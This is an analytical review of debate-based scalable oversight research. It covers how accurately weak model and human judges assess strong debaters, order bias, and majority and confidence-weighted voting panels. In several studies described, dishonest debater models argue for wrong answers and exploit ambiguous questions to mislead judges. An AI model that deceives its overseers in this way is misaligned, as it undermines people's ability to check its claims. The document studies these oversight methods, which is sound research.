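Model judges often chose an answer because of its position, first or second, whatever the arguments. The worst case was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The team tried it as a source of confidence estimates, but it always predicted answer A. GPT-4-Turbo was much better, but it still sometimes changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, and could be more than 98% confident both times.

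To deal with this, the team showed each model judge the same arguments twice, with the two sides swapped. They did not explain how they scored a pair of opposite verdicts. If both verdicts count towards the average, each such pair adds one right verdict and one wrong one, so a judge that always picks A scores exactly 50%.

If a model judge is right in both orders on 60 out of 100 debates, wrong in both on 15, and split on 25, its accuracy is 60 + 12.5, or 72.5%. This score describes the judge fairly because a preference for either position can't inflate it. But the procedure gives no answer on the 25 split debates. A majority vote would need another vote to settle them, which Khan's team didn't need because they wanted to measure the judge rather than decide the debates.

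The same model reads the same arguments both times, so its two verdicts don't amount to a panel of two judges. If it misunderstands the story or is misled by a quotation in one order, it will probably make the same mistake in the other. Swapping the order cancels order bias in the average but doesn't correct the judge's other mistakes.

### Google DeepMind: four judges and nine tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these results held outside short stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and judge had the same information. The ninth combined text and images.

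Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, played both debaters. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B, though only Pro 1.5 could handle images. Kenton and colleagues plotted each judge's accuracy separately, without listing the figures, and did not combine the verdicts of different judges. Pro 1.5 was the most accurate judge, followed by Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5 at roughly the same level, and then Gemma 7B.

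Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on all the tasks, although on the five tasks without a hidden article it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. The result there depended on who was judging:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
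| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so it did not represent a weak supervisor well. The researchers treated the two judges between them in strength as the most informative, and those two gained little or nothing. On the tasks with a hidden article, however, debate helped every judge except Gemma.

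A panel of these four would therefore combine judges that benefit from debate and judges that do better without it. Some of the judges might also share preferences. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested, and Kenton's team speculated that models favour arguments from their own family. If so, a second Gemini judge would repeat the first one's bias instead of offsetting it.

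Another comparison suggests that some questions are hard for judges generally. In one version of consultancy, the consultant argued for the answer it believed instead of an assigned one. When its chosen answer was wrong, it fooled judges more often than when the experimenters had assigned it a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the questions the consultant got wrong were harder than average. If so, judges would tend to err on the same questions, which limits how much a majority vote can help.

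The team also looked at 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Another judge could have reached the right answer from the same transcript. The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a reading that suited its answer. A second judge might well accept the same reading, so whether more judges would help seems to depend on the task as much as on the judges.

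Kenton and colleagues repeated the order test and found less need to score both orders. Judges did favour one position, more so in debate than in the other protocols, but scoring both orders instead of one random order made no significant difference to mean accuracy. They recommended randomising the order, which takes half as many runs. When Khan's team used a single order, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that preferred the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was. Kenton's team had already randomised the position in their single-order test, and they generated new debates for the reversed order. They averaged the two scores for each question, so a question judged correctly in only one order counted as half.

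### What an average says about a panel

Neither team published how often different judges were right on the same debates. Their averages still put limits on what a majority vote could have achieved. Take three judges whose accuracies add up to S, and let M be the accuracy of their majority vote. When the majority is right, two or three judges are right. When it is wrong, none or one is. S therefore has to lie between 2M and 3M + (1 − M), which gives

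$$\frac{S-1}{2} \le M \le \frac{S}{2}$$

with 100% as the ceiling. Applied to three equally good judges at some of the accuracies that Khan and colleagues reported, the limits are wide:

| Accuracy of each judge | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (people, debate) | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 76% (models, debate) | 64% | 85% | 100% |
| 54% (models, consultancy) | 31% | 56% | 81% |

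More accurate judges limit how much a majority vote can lose. A majority of three people at 88% accuracy will be right at least 82% of the time, however their mistakes overlap. With three model judges at the published average of 76%, the majority could be right as little as 64% of the time or could never err.

Averages also don't show how often two judges disagreed. In a tournament between 20 debaters, Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same matches. All three put the same debaters in the top three places and ranked the bottom four in the same order. But in a match between a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater and a much stronger GPT-4-Turbo debater, the weaker side won 18.1% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 30.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two judges could have disagreed on anywhere from 12.3% of the verdicts, if GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the weaker side every time GPT-4-Turbo did, to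 48.5%, if they never chose it in the same debate.

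## An AI jury of 2025 whose verdicts its authors set aside

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied how confident language models were in 60 three-round policy debates. Each debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The estimates averaged 73% at the start and 83% at the end, although two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%. Prasad and Nguyen also gave each debate to six model judges, combined the six verdicts, and published how often the judges split. The combined verdicts would have let them compare each debater's confidence with its results, but they decided not to rely on the verdicts.

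### Six jurors from three models

The jury consisted of two copies each of qwq-32b, gemini-pro-1.5 and deepseek-chat. Two of these models also debated, so a juror could be reading its own model's speeches. The prompt set out the debate round by round, with the Opposition's speech last in each round. Each juror picked the Proposition or the Opposition as the winner and gave a confidence. Prasad and Nguyen added up the confidences behind each side, and the side with the higher total won.

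This confidence-weighted vote is nearly a majority vote. Two dissenters can overrule four jurors only if they are, on average, more than twice as confident. The confidences therefore mattered mostly in the seven debates where the jury split three to three. Model judges break such ties poorly if their confidence is unreliable, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had found them consistently overconfident.

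Prasad and Nguyen gave three reasons for setting the verdicts aside. The jury was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3%). The Opposition won 43 debates (71.7%), although the topics were meant to be balanced. There was also no known correct answer to check the verdicts against.

### Whether 38.3% is low

Six jurors have to agree for a unanimous verdict, so unanimity is rare when they vote at random. If each juror independently favours the Opposition with probability q, the chance that all six agree is

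$$q^6 + (1-q)^6$$

Six independent jurors with no preference would be unanimous in 3.1% of debates, or about two in 60. A lean to one side makes unanimity more likely, so a fair comparison has to account for it. If each juror independently favoured the Opposition 62% of the time, the Opposition would win about 72% of debates, assuming that ties go either way equally often, and the jury would be unanimous in 6%.

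| Split among the six jurors | Debates observed | Expected from independent jurors at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 23 | 3.6 |
| 5–1 | 11 | 14.3 |
| 4–2 | 19 | 26.4 |
| 3–3 | 7 | 15.7 |

The jury was unanimous more than six times as often as its overall lean would predict if all six jurors voted independently. That assumption is generous, because each juror had a twin. If twins always agreed, the jury would really have three members. Three independent jurors who each favour the Opposition 65% of the time would also give it about 72% of debates, and they would be unanimous in about 32%, or 19 debates in 60. The jury's actual count of 23 is within the normal range of chance variation around 19.

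The twins didn't always agree, though. When the jury splits 5–1 or 3–3, as it did in 18 debates, at least one pair of twins must be divided. In a 4–2 split, the two dissenters could be twins or could come from different models. Across all 180 pairs of twin verdicts, the twins must have contradicted each other between 10% and 39% of the time. Prasad and Nguyen also observed that identical debates could receive different verdicts. The chance level for this jury is therefore between 6% and 32%, and the jury exceeded it.

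Unanimity rates also fall as panels grow, so they are hard to compare between studies. Raw agreement, the share of juror pairs that agree, doesn't have this problem. Six jurors make 15 pairs. All 15 agree when there are no dissenters, 10 when there is one, 7 when there are two and 6 when there are three. Over the 60 debates, 630 of 900 pairs agreed, or 70%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. The material was different, but 70% doesn't look low by comparison.

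Correcting the 70% for chance requires the Opposition's share of all 360 votes. If the side with more jurors always won, the published splits put this share between 52% and 75%, which gives a kappa between 0.20 and 0.40. With those values, the formula for effective votes makes the six jurors worth between two and three independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because good jurors should agree when one side has clearly debated better, and the formula discounts that agreement as much as it would a shared mistake.

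### A lean that voting makes stronger

The Opposition's 43 wins are harder to attribute to chance. If each side were equally likely to win every debate, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

Voting cancels some of the jurors' random mistakes but strengthens any lean they share. If independent jurors each choose the Opposition 62% of the time, a panel of six gives it 72% of debates and a panel of 25 gives it about 89%. The larger panel's decisions would look more stable only because they reflect the lean more reliably.

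*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that 26 models tended to lean the same way when marking Thai bar-exam essays. On three of the 15 items, one of the three human examiners gave marks of 1 or 2 while the other two gave 6 to 8, and 22 of the models leaned towards the higher marks. A vote among the models would make this two-to-one dispute between experts look nearly settled, but the size of the majority would not be evidence that the stricter examiner was wrong.

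One possible cause of the jury's lean is the order of the speeches. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) studied this with debates from a website where the audience voted on the winner. They built a balanced set in which each side opened equally often and won equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side against the motion in 67% of the debates where that side spoke last, but in only 39% of those where the other side did. GPT-4 also tended to favour the last speaker. Both models date from 2023 and neither was part of the 2025 jury, so these results make an order effect in that jury plausible but don't show that there was one.

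Human audiences may lean the same way. In the original, unbalanced data of Liu, Liu and He, the side against the motion won 63% of three-round debates, and it usually spoke last. At that rate, it would win about 38 of 60 debates, and 43 is not clearly different. A lean that people share is not necessarily correct, because the last speech may have swayed the audiences, but it may also really be easier to argue against a change of policy than for one.

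The direction of the order effect is also uncertain. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories. These judges were right 63% of the time when the side naming the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests a preference for the first speaker, but the difference may come from the stories, because there were only four and the side naming the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

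### Disagreement without a correct answer

The third reason, that there was no correct answer, also makes the other two harder to interpret. Two jurors in a policy debate can understand every argument and still disagree about which ones matter most, whereas a dissenting judge in a debate about a short story is either right or wrong.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) separated these two kinds of disagreement by asking people to compare answers on single attributes as well as overall. Pairs of raters agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of single attributes (92%), but in only 246 of 396 choices of an overall winner (62%). Most of the cases were chosen for disagreement, so 62% isn't a typical rate. Still, these raters mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses and weighted them differently. A majority vote among them reflects the most common set of priorities, and it would be odd to call the minority's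 votes errors.

More detailed instructions, for example on how to weigh evidence against rhetoric, could make jurors agree more often. The jury would then apply one standard more consistently, but whether that standard was the right one for deciding a policy debate would still be a matter of opinion.

Researchers often use agreement as evidence of quality when they have nothing else to check. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues warn that consensus, majority votes and model judges' scores can miss serious failures, such as one participant dominating the others or the group converging too early. They propose also measuring the debate process, including how much participants respond to each other and how unevenly influence is spread. For a jury whose members never confer, the nearest equivalent would be to test what changes its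 verdicts.

Checking that a judge agrees with people can also miss problems. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had models rate debate speeches and found that some agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but that strong model judges tended to give lower scores than people. A judge can rank speeches much as people do and still be consistently harsher, just as a jury can often identify the better debater and still favour one side.

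### What it would have taken to keep the jury

Prasad and Nguyen were right not to treat these verdicts as the true results. Their main finding didn't depend on them, because if both debaters claim a 75% chance of winning, at least one is overconfident, whoever wins. The jury's lean toward the Opposition, which won 43 of the 60 debates, was a good reason to doubt the verdicts. The low rate of unanimity was a weak one, since the lean would have been just as suspicious if all six jurors had agreed on every debate. A few more tests could have shown where the lean came from.

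The easiest check would have been to show the jury every debate again with the Proposition's speech last in each round. If the Opposition won 72% of debates when it spoke last and 54% when it spoke first, its average would be 63%. The 13 points above 50% would then come from the side or the topics, and speaking order would shift the result by 9 points in either direction. This check would have taken 360 more verdicts and no new debates, unless speeches replied to others in the same round. In that case, the swap would put some replies before the arguments they answer, and the debaters would have to argue again in the new order. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) ran a similar check on a system that uses debates to detect misinformation, changing the speaking order and side labels on 100 real and 100 fake news items and measuring how much the scores changed.

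Swapping the order would not explain the remaining 13 points. It would help to reword half of the motions so that the Proposition sometimes defends current policy. If wins then depended on a side's policy position and not its label, the likely cause would be the topics or a preference among the jurors for keeping things as they are.

Human verdicts could have shown whether people who read the same debates also favoured the Opposition. Prasad and Nguyen compared the jury with human experts, but only on six debates. A jury that agrees with experts 70% of the time would match them on all six in about 12% of such tests, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence. For *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), three student volunteers each judged 50 debates that GPT-4 had also judged. They agreed with it on 43, 41 and 38. With 50 debates, an agreement rate of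 82% (41 matches) is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to rule out chance agreement. If people judged the jury's debates in the same way, half of them would need to see the speeches in the opposite order, because they might otherwise share the jury's order bias.

Debates on questions with known answers would have tested the jury most directly. If the Opposition is right in half the debates, a jury that is right in 90% of those and 50% of the rest is 70% accurate overall and gives the Opposition 70% of the wins. The gap between 90% and 50% measures the jury's lean toward the Opposition, whether or not the topics are balanced. Known answers also show whether jurors make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 health-related items that one judge model had got wrong. Three other models repeated its wrong answer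 in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

A jury that passes such a test on factual questions might still favor one side on policy questions, where it has less information to judge by. For judgments of taste or persuasion, the available standard is usually human preferences, and a jury can be scored against those. *LLMAdBench* (2026) did this for advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight models with no special training predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

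## Human panels in 2026: voting, weighted voting and discussion

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people on the same debate, which none of the studies so far had done. Their work was accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They analysed verdicts from 507 people, each of whom judged one debate or one consultancy, and gave separate results for single judges, voting panels and discussion groups.

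### Claims that people half know

The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including controlled nuclear fusion, mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules of life) and images of black holes. The team wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims, ten for each topic.

Each topic also has a pair of general beliefs, one true and one false. For supersonic aircraft, the true belief is that people have built them and the false one is that nobody has managed to. One of the ten debates on this topic is about American policy in the 1970s. The correct claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when supersonic flight proved unworkable. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever flew will find the false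 claim more natural.

Participants first chose one of the two general beliefs. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true one grounded judges and the others erroneous judges. Participants then chose one of the two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they answered the specific question again. Before the debate, participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs in about 67% of cases, so the general belief influenced the specific answer but did not determine it.

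Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Both had to argue from the general belief behind their claim. In the supersonic debate, one pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other answered that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Unlike the debates about short stories, these had no source text to check quotations against, and participants had agreed not to look anything up.

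The researchers recruited about 690 English speakers through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They also randomly removed some judges of any kind that was too common, so that about half the judges started with the wrong general belief. The rows in the results tables add up to 493 people, not 507. No domain expert checked the claims, so the answer key may contain some errors.

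### Real rooms and reconstructed panels

In the discussion condition, people read the debate and answered alone, then entered an online chat room with one to three other participants. A researcher acted as a neutral coordinator, posting prepared prompts to get everyone to contribute and closing the room after three to ten minutes. Participants didn't have to agree, so there was no group verdict, and the researchers scored each person's final answer.

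In the mixed condition, one person talked with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the two claims. The models used invented personas, and participants weren't told who or what they were talking to. The researchers again scored the person's own answer.

Carro and colleagues assembled the voting panels afterwards, in groups of three, from people who had read the same debate in the single-judge, discussion or mixed condition. Khan's team had instead pooled verdicts from different debates on the same question. For people who later entered a chat room, Carro and colleagues counted the verdict given before any discussion, so no panel member had influenced another.

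For each panel, the researchers calculated a majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote, which added up the confidences behind each claim. They also applied both rules to the answers from before the debate.

| Condition | Unit scored | Before debate | After debate | After discussion | p, before to after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 0.028 |
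| Discussion rooms | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 0.118 |
| Mixed rooms | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | 0.028 |
| Weighted vote | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | 0.028 |

The p-values include a correction for the number of tests. Those for the changes during discussion are 1.0 in both kinds of room. Consultancy, with 80 judges, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

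Across 72 panels, the majority vote was right 31 times before the debate and 45 times after it. The weighted vote was right 33 times before and 47 times after, which is two more than the majority vote at each point, and both methods improved by 14 panels.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produces the largest gains of all the panel designs. The table shows increases of 19.4 percentage points for both kinds of vote and 11.0 for the discussion rooms. But these increases compare answers before and after a debate, so they include the effect of the debate itself. For the same reason, the p-value of 0.028 is evidence that panels did better after the debate than before, but not that a panel does better than one person.

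The first three rows of the table can be combined to estimate the effect of the debate itself, because all 324 people in them read and answered alone until the debate ended. Before the debate, 157 of them (48.5%) were right, and afterwards 190 (58.6%) were. The debate corrected 58 people and misled 25. The differences between the three conditions, including the single judges' low starting point, are no larger than chance would explain, so the combined gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of what debate does for one person than the 16-point gain in the first row.

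Of the 216 people in the voting panels, 43 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 changed from right to wrong. These changes raised individual accuracy by 13.0 points, two thirds of the panels' 19.4-point gain. Voting accounts for the other third, or 6.5 points.

Part of even that third comes from a worse starting point. The debate moved these judges from below 50%, where a majority vote tends to do harm, to above 50%, where it tends to help. Their average accuracy isn't among the published results, but if it matched the 58.6% of the larger pool after the debate, it must have been about 45.7% before:

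| | One judge (estimated) | Majority of three, if independent | Majority of three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 45.7% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| After the debate | 58.6% | 62.8% | 62.5% |

On this estimate, voting subtracted 2.6 points before the debate and added 3.9 after it. The 3.9 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to replace a single judge with a panel, because the panel would vote only after reading the debate. The benefit is real if it holds up, but small for three times as many judges.

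The observed results are very close to what independent voting predicts. This is encouraging, since people who read the same transcript could easily have made the same mistakes, but the panels' accuracy alone can't show that their errors were independent. If panel members were right 61% of the time after the debate, independent votes would have reached 66%, and the observed 62.5% would suggest correlated errors.

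There are also too few panels to establish a gain of this size. A majority vote differs from the average of its members only when the panel splits. If two of three members are right, the vote scores 100% while the members average 67%, and if only one is right, the vote scores 0% while they average 33%. The gain from voting therefore depends on how many more panels split 2–1 for the right answer than against it. With independent judges at 58.6% accuracy, about 52 of the 72 panels would split, roughly 31 for the right answer and 22 against, and chance would typically move that difference of nine by about seven. This gives the estimated gain of 3.9 points a standard error of a little over three points. Detecting a four-point gain reliably would take about 350 panels, or more than a thousand people.

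Luck in who sat on the panels may also have raised the headline figure. If nobody sat on two panels, 108 of the 324 people were not on any panel. Among them, debate corrected 15 and misled 10, a gain of 4.6 points compared with 13.0 for the panel members. The difference could easily be chance. But independent panels with the average accuracy of the whole pool would have gone from about 47.7% to 62.8%, a gain of 15 points, slightly less than the single judges' 16.3.

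Debate improved people's answers, and voting probably improved them a little more. The panel score of 62.5% is not unusually high, since the discussion-room participants were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate alone, without any vote. The study's data are public, and counting how many panels had zero, one, two or three correct members would resolve most of the uncertainty about voting. The count would also give the inter-judge agreement, which Carro and colleagues don't report for their human panels.

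### The balance of beliefs on the panel

Accuracy depended far more on the members' starting beliefs than on the voting rule. Half of the 72 panels had a grounded majority, and the accuracy of their majority votes rose from 66.7% to 83.3% after the debate. In the other half, which had an erroneous majority, it rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Individual judges show the same pattern. Across the three conditions, grounded judges were right 70% of the time after the debate and erroneous judges 44%. Debate helped the erroneous judges more, but they had more room to improve, and no change within either group was statistically significant after correction. Voting would make the erroneous judges less accurate, because a majority of three independent judges who are each right 44% of the time would be right only 41% of the time.

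Voting could help overall in this study because the researchers had kept the two kinds of judge roughly equal in number. An overseer who recruits a panel for a real question gets whatever mix of beliefs the public has. If the accuracies of 70% and 44% carried over, the average judge would drop below 50% once about 77% of recruits held the wrong belief, and voting would then reduce accuracy. The study therefore supports using panels for questions on which people are divided or uninformed, but gives little support for using them on popular misconceptions.

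An overseer can't fix this by choosing grounded judges, because identifying them would require already knowing the answer to the general question. The researchers instead tried using confidence as a sign of accuracy, since that doesn't require the answer key.

### Why weighting changed only two verdicts

People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Of the pooled verdicts from the single-judge and discussion experiments, 61.3% were right. The figure was 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. This last group made up 27.6% of the pool, so verdicts with a confidence below 85 must have been right about 56% of the time.

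Weighting votes by confidence is worthwhile if confident people are more accurate than hesitant ones. If they are equally accurate, the weights add noise to the vote, and if confident people are less accurate, the weights do harm. Choosing good weights also requires knowing how strongly confidence is related to accuracy.

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give an example with three students who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. One says innocent and puts the chance of being right at 76%. The other two say guilty, each at 51%. If the three formed their opinions independently and their confidences are accurate, the logarithmic weights are 1.15 for the first student and 0.04 for each of the others, so the group should say innocent, with 75% confidence. Adding the raw percentages gives a guilty verdict, by 102 to 76, because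 it treats an opinion at 51% as worth two thirds of one at 76% when it is worth almost nothing.

Carro and colleagues added up the judges' raw confidences. Under their rule, a lone judge can overrule the other two only if those two report less than 50 on average, because confidence is capped at 100. The average confidence after the debate was 67.5, so the third judge could not have overruled most majorities. It isn't surprising that the weighted vote came out only two panels ahead.

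Logarithmic weights would use more of the information. Verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time and would get a weight of about 1.10. The rest were right 56% of the time and would get about 0.25. One confident judge would overrule two hesitant ones, and if two confident judges disagreed, the third would decide.

Even so, the benefit would be small. If 27.6% of judges are confident in this sense and all judges err independently, a plain majority of three would be right 66.7% of the time and the logarithmic rule 69.5%. That difference also amounts to two panels in 72. Dividing the confidence scale more finely might raise accuracy somewhat more, but the researchers would need to estimate the accuracies from one set of people and test the weights on another.

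The confidences can't go straight into the logarithmic formula, because they aren't probabilities. A judge who reported a confidence of 40 would get a negative weight, so their vote would count for the other side.

The weighting rule came from *ReConcile* (2023), a system in which several different language models discuss a question and then vote. Raw confidence worked less well as a weight in its tests because models tend to report high confidence for nearly everything, so *ReConcile* rescales the scores before voting. With rescaling, the weighted vote did better on the StrategyQA question set than either a majority vote or the most confident model's answer. Carro and colleagues left out the rescaling for their human panels. People in their study used the lower part of the scale more than models usually do, so rescaling may have been less necessary, but verdicts given with confidence of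 85 or above were still right only 75% of the time.

Accurate confidences wouldn't make the votes independent. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists whose diagnoses all depend on the quality of one X-ray. In a debate, a weak case by the honest side could make several readers confident in the wrong answer, and adding their confidences would count the same reason several times.

### Discussion raised confidence and left accuracy alone

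Discussion barely changed accuracy in the human chat rooms. Of 127 people, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after it; six changed to the correct answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

That rise would matter for anyone who wanted to hold the weighted vote after a discussion, because weights estimated beforehand would no longer fit. The researchers compare it with what happened in consultancy, where confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy fell slightly. In both cases, people became surer without becoming more accurate, so the same reported confidence meant a lower chance of being right.

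Only 13 of 127 people, about 10%, changed their answer. If opinions in a room of three were independent and right 63% of the time, about 70% of rooms would start with a two-to-one split. For all of those rooms to reach agreement, at least one person in each would have to switch, or about 23% of participants. The actual rate was less than half that, which suggests that many rooms ended as divided as they began and that discussion did little to combine their members' judgments.

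The discussions might have helped if participants had been given more time or required to agree. The researchers kept them short because oversight has to be affordable, and they had some precedent. Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that one-minute discussions in small groups were enough to improve aggregate performance. But the researchers scored the chat rooms on individual answers, not aggregate ones. Comparing each room's majority vote before and after discussion would have been closer to the 2018 study, although rooms of two or four people can tie.

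Another reason may be that the judges had little to tell each other. Meyen and colleagues had 21 students work in groups of three on a task where members had different evidence to share. Each student watched a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks, guessed whether a fair or a biased coin had produced the colours, and stated their confidence. The same coin produced all three sequences in a group, so the students could combine their evidence by talking. Their joint decisions were as accurate as a vote with logarithmic weights, and more accurate than a simulated majority vote, even though the groups weighted their members' judgments somewhat more equally than the logarithmic formula would.

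The people in the chat rooms had all read the same debate. They could point out an argument that someone had missed or mention something they knew about the subject, but no one had separate evidence that the others needed. This explanation fits both results, but it remains a guess because the two tasks are so different. Giving each judge in a room a different debate on the same claim could test it.

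### One person and two models

In the mixed rooms, 53 of 105 people were right before the debate, 57 after it and 60 after the discussion. During the discussion, nine people changed to the correct answer and six to the wrong one. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and Carro and colleagues describe them as modest. Confidence rose at each stage, from 63.5 to 71.1, then to 76.1.

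These rooms don't seem like panels in the usual sense. The instructions gave one model the true general belief and the other the false one, and each argued for the matching claim. For the person in the room, the discussion was rather like a second, shorter debate on the same question, with contributions of up to 50 words and the chance to reply. Three more of the 105 participants got the right answer, which is weak evidence that the discussion helped.

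The models also gave their own verdicts, which the researchers reported separately. After the debate, the models with the true belief were right in 98.8% of cases and those with the false belief in 32.6%. After the discussion, these figures dropped to 88.4% and 24.4%. The two models agreed with each other in 33.7% of cases at both stages.

These percentages fit 86 pairs of models, so we can work out the number of pairs with each outcome. After the debate, both models were right in 28 pairs, both were wrong in one, and they disagreed in 57. After the discussion, they still disagreed in 57, but both were right in only 20 and both were wrong in nine. The models agreed in 29 pairs both times, so the agreement rate alone would not show that more of them agreed on a wrong answer after the discussion.

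Nobody took a vote in the mixed rooms. In a majority vote, the person would have decided the outcome whenever the two models disagreed, which happened in about two thirds of the rooms. If people were as accurate in those rooms as in the others, a vote would have been right about 69% of the time after the debate but before the discussion, and 61% after the discussion. Both figures are higher than the person's own accuracy. However, an overseer couldn't count on repeating the 69%, because it depends on having given one of the two models the correct belief in advance.

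## Model panels in 2026: votes, forced agreement and mixed membership

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models and collected more than 75,000 verdicts, compared with 507 from people. Because models are cheap to run, the researchers could plan every panel in advance instead of assembling panels from whoever had taken part. They could also choose what each judge believed, and that choice largely determined how accurate a vote would be before any judge had read a debate. This makes the model results harder to interpret than the human ones.

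### Telling a model what to believe

People often start with mistaken beliefs about supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion, but models usually get the facts right. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the correct claim 85% of the time before the debate, which left few mistakes to correct. Its accuracy fell to 79% after the debate, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

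The researchers therefore wrote a general belief, true or false, into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. Each judge had to answer "authentically from this perspective". When it gave a verdict, they also instructed it to rely only on this belief and the arguments, ignore its general knowledge, and change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

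Assigning beliefs to the models mostly worked. Before the debate, their specific answers matched the assigned beliefs in 87% of cases, while people's answers matched their own beliefs in 67%. Debate did little to weaken Claude Sonnet 4's false beliefs. When it judged alone, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

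Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have seen a conflict between keeping to a perspective and revising it. A judge that kept a false belief may have found the arguments weak or may just have been following instructions.

### Panels that differ in one judge

Most panels were uniform, with three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and their beliefs always split 2–1 or 4–3. Each debate went to two panels of each size, one with a grounded majority and one with an erroneous majority. The two panels differed in one judge's belief, while the other judges kept their beliefs and their places in the order of presentation. Each of the 100 claims was debated with the arguments in both orders, and the voting results cover 198 panels of each kind.

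In the voting condition, each judge read the debate and gave a verdict and a confidence without seeing the others' answers. In the discussion conditions, the judges went through three rounds, all responding at the same time in each:

- In round one, each judge gave its own verdict and listed the points it wanted to raise.
- In round two, each judge read everyone's points and replied to them.
- In round three, each judge read the whole exchange and gave a final answer.

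The second-round replies appeared in reverse order so that no judge always came first. In one version of the discussion, judges could disagree at the end, while in the other they were told from the start to all agree by the third round.

As with human judges, the researchers scored individual judges after free discussion and whole panels after a vote or forced agreement. In their significance tests, they treated all panels that judged the same claim as one cluster, so the 396 panels provide much less information than 396 separate claims would.

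### Why the votes stayed near 50%

If every judge repeats its assigned belief, panels with a grounded majority are always right and panels with an erroneous majority are always wrong. Half the panels are of each kind, so votes are right 50% of the time.

The average stays at 50% even if judges sometimes depart from their beliefs, as long as both kinds do so equally often. If grounded judges are right 90% of the time and erroneous judges 10%, a panel with two erroneous judges is wrong exactly as often as a panel with two grounded judges is right. The same holds for panels of seven.

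Votes can beat 50% only if grounded judges keep to the truth more reliably than erroneous judges keep to their mistake. Let g and e be the accuracies of the two kinds of judge. If they err independently, the average accuracy of three-judge votes over both kinds of panel is

$$\frac{(g+e)^2 + 2ge\,(1-g-e)}{2}$$

The formula equals one half whenever g + e = 1. For Claude Sonnet 4 as a single judge after the debate, g was 0.934 and e was 0.081. With these values, the formula gives 51.4%, compared with 50.8% for one judge. Even independent votes would therefore have added less than a percentage point, so the finding that voting does not help is mostly a result of this set-up.

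The judges in uniform panels were probably far from independent, too. In the voting condition, the published prompts do not distinguish between judges with the same belief, and the researchers ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most random variation. Judges with the same belief should therefore nearly always agree, so the larger group decides the vote.

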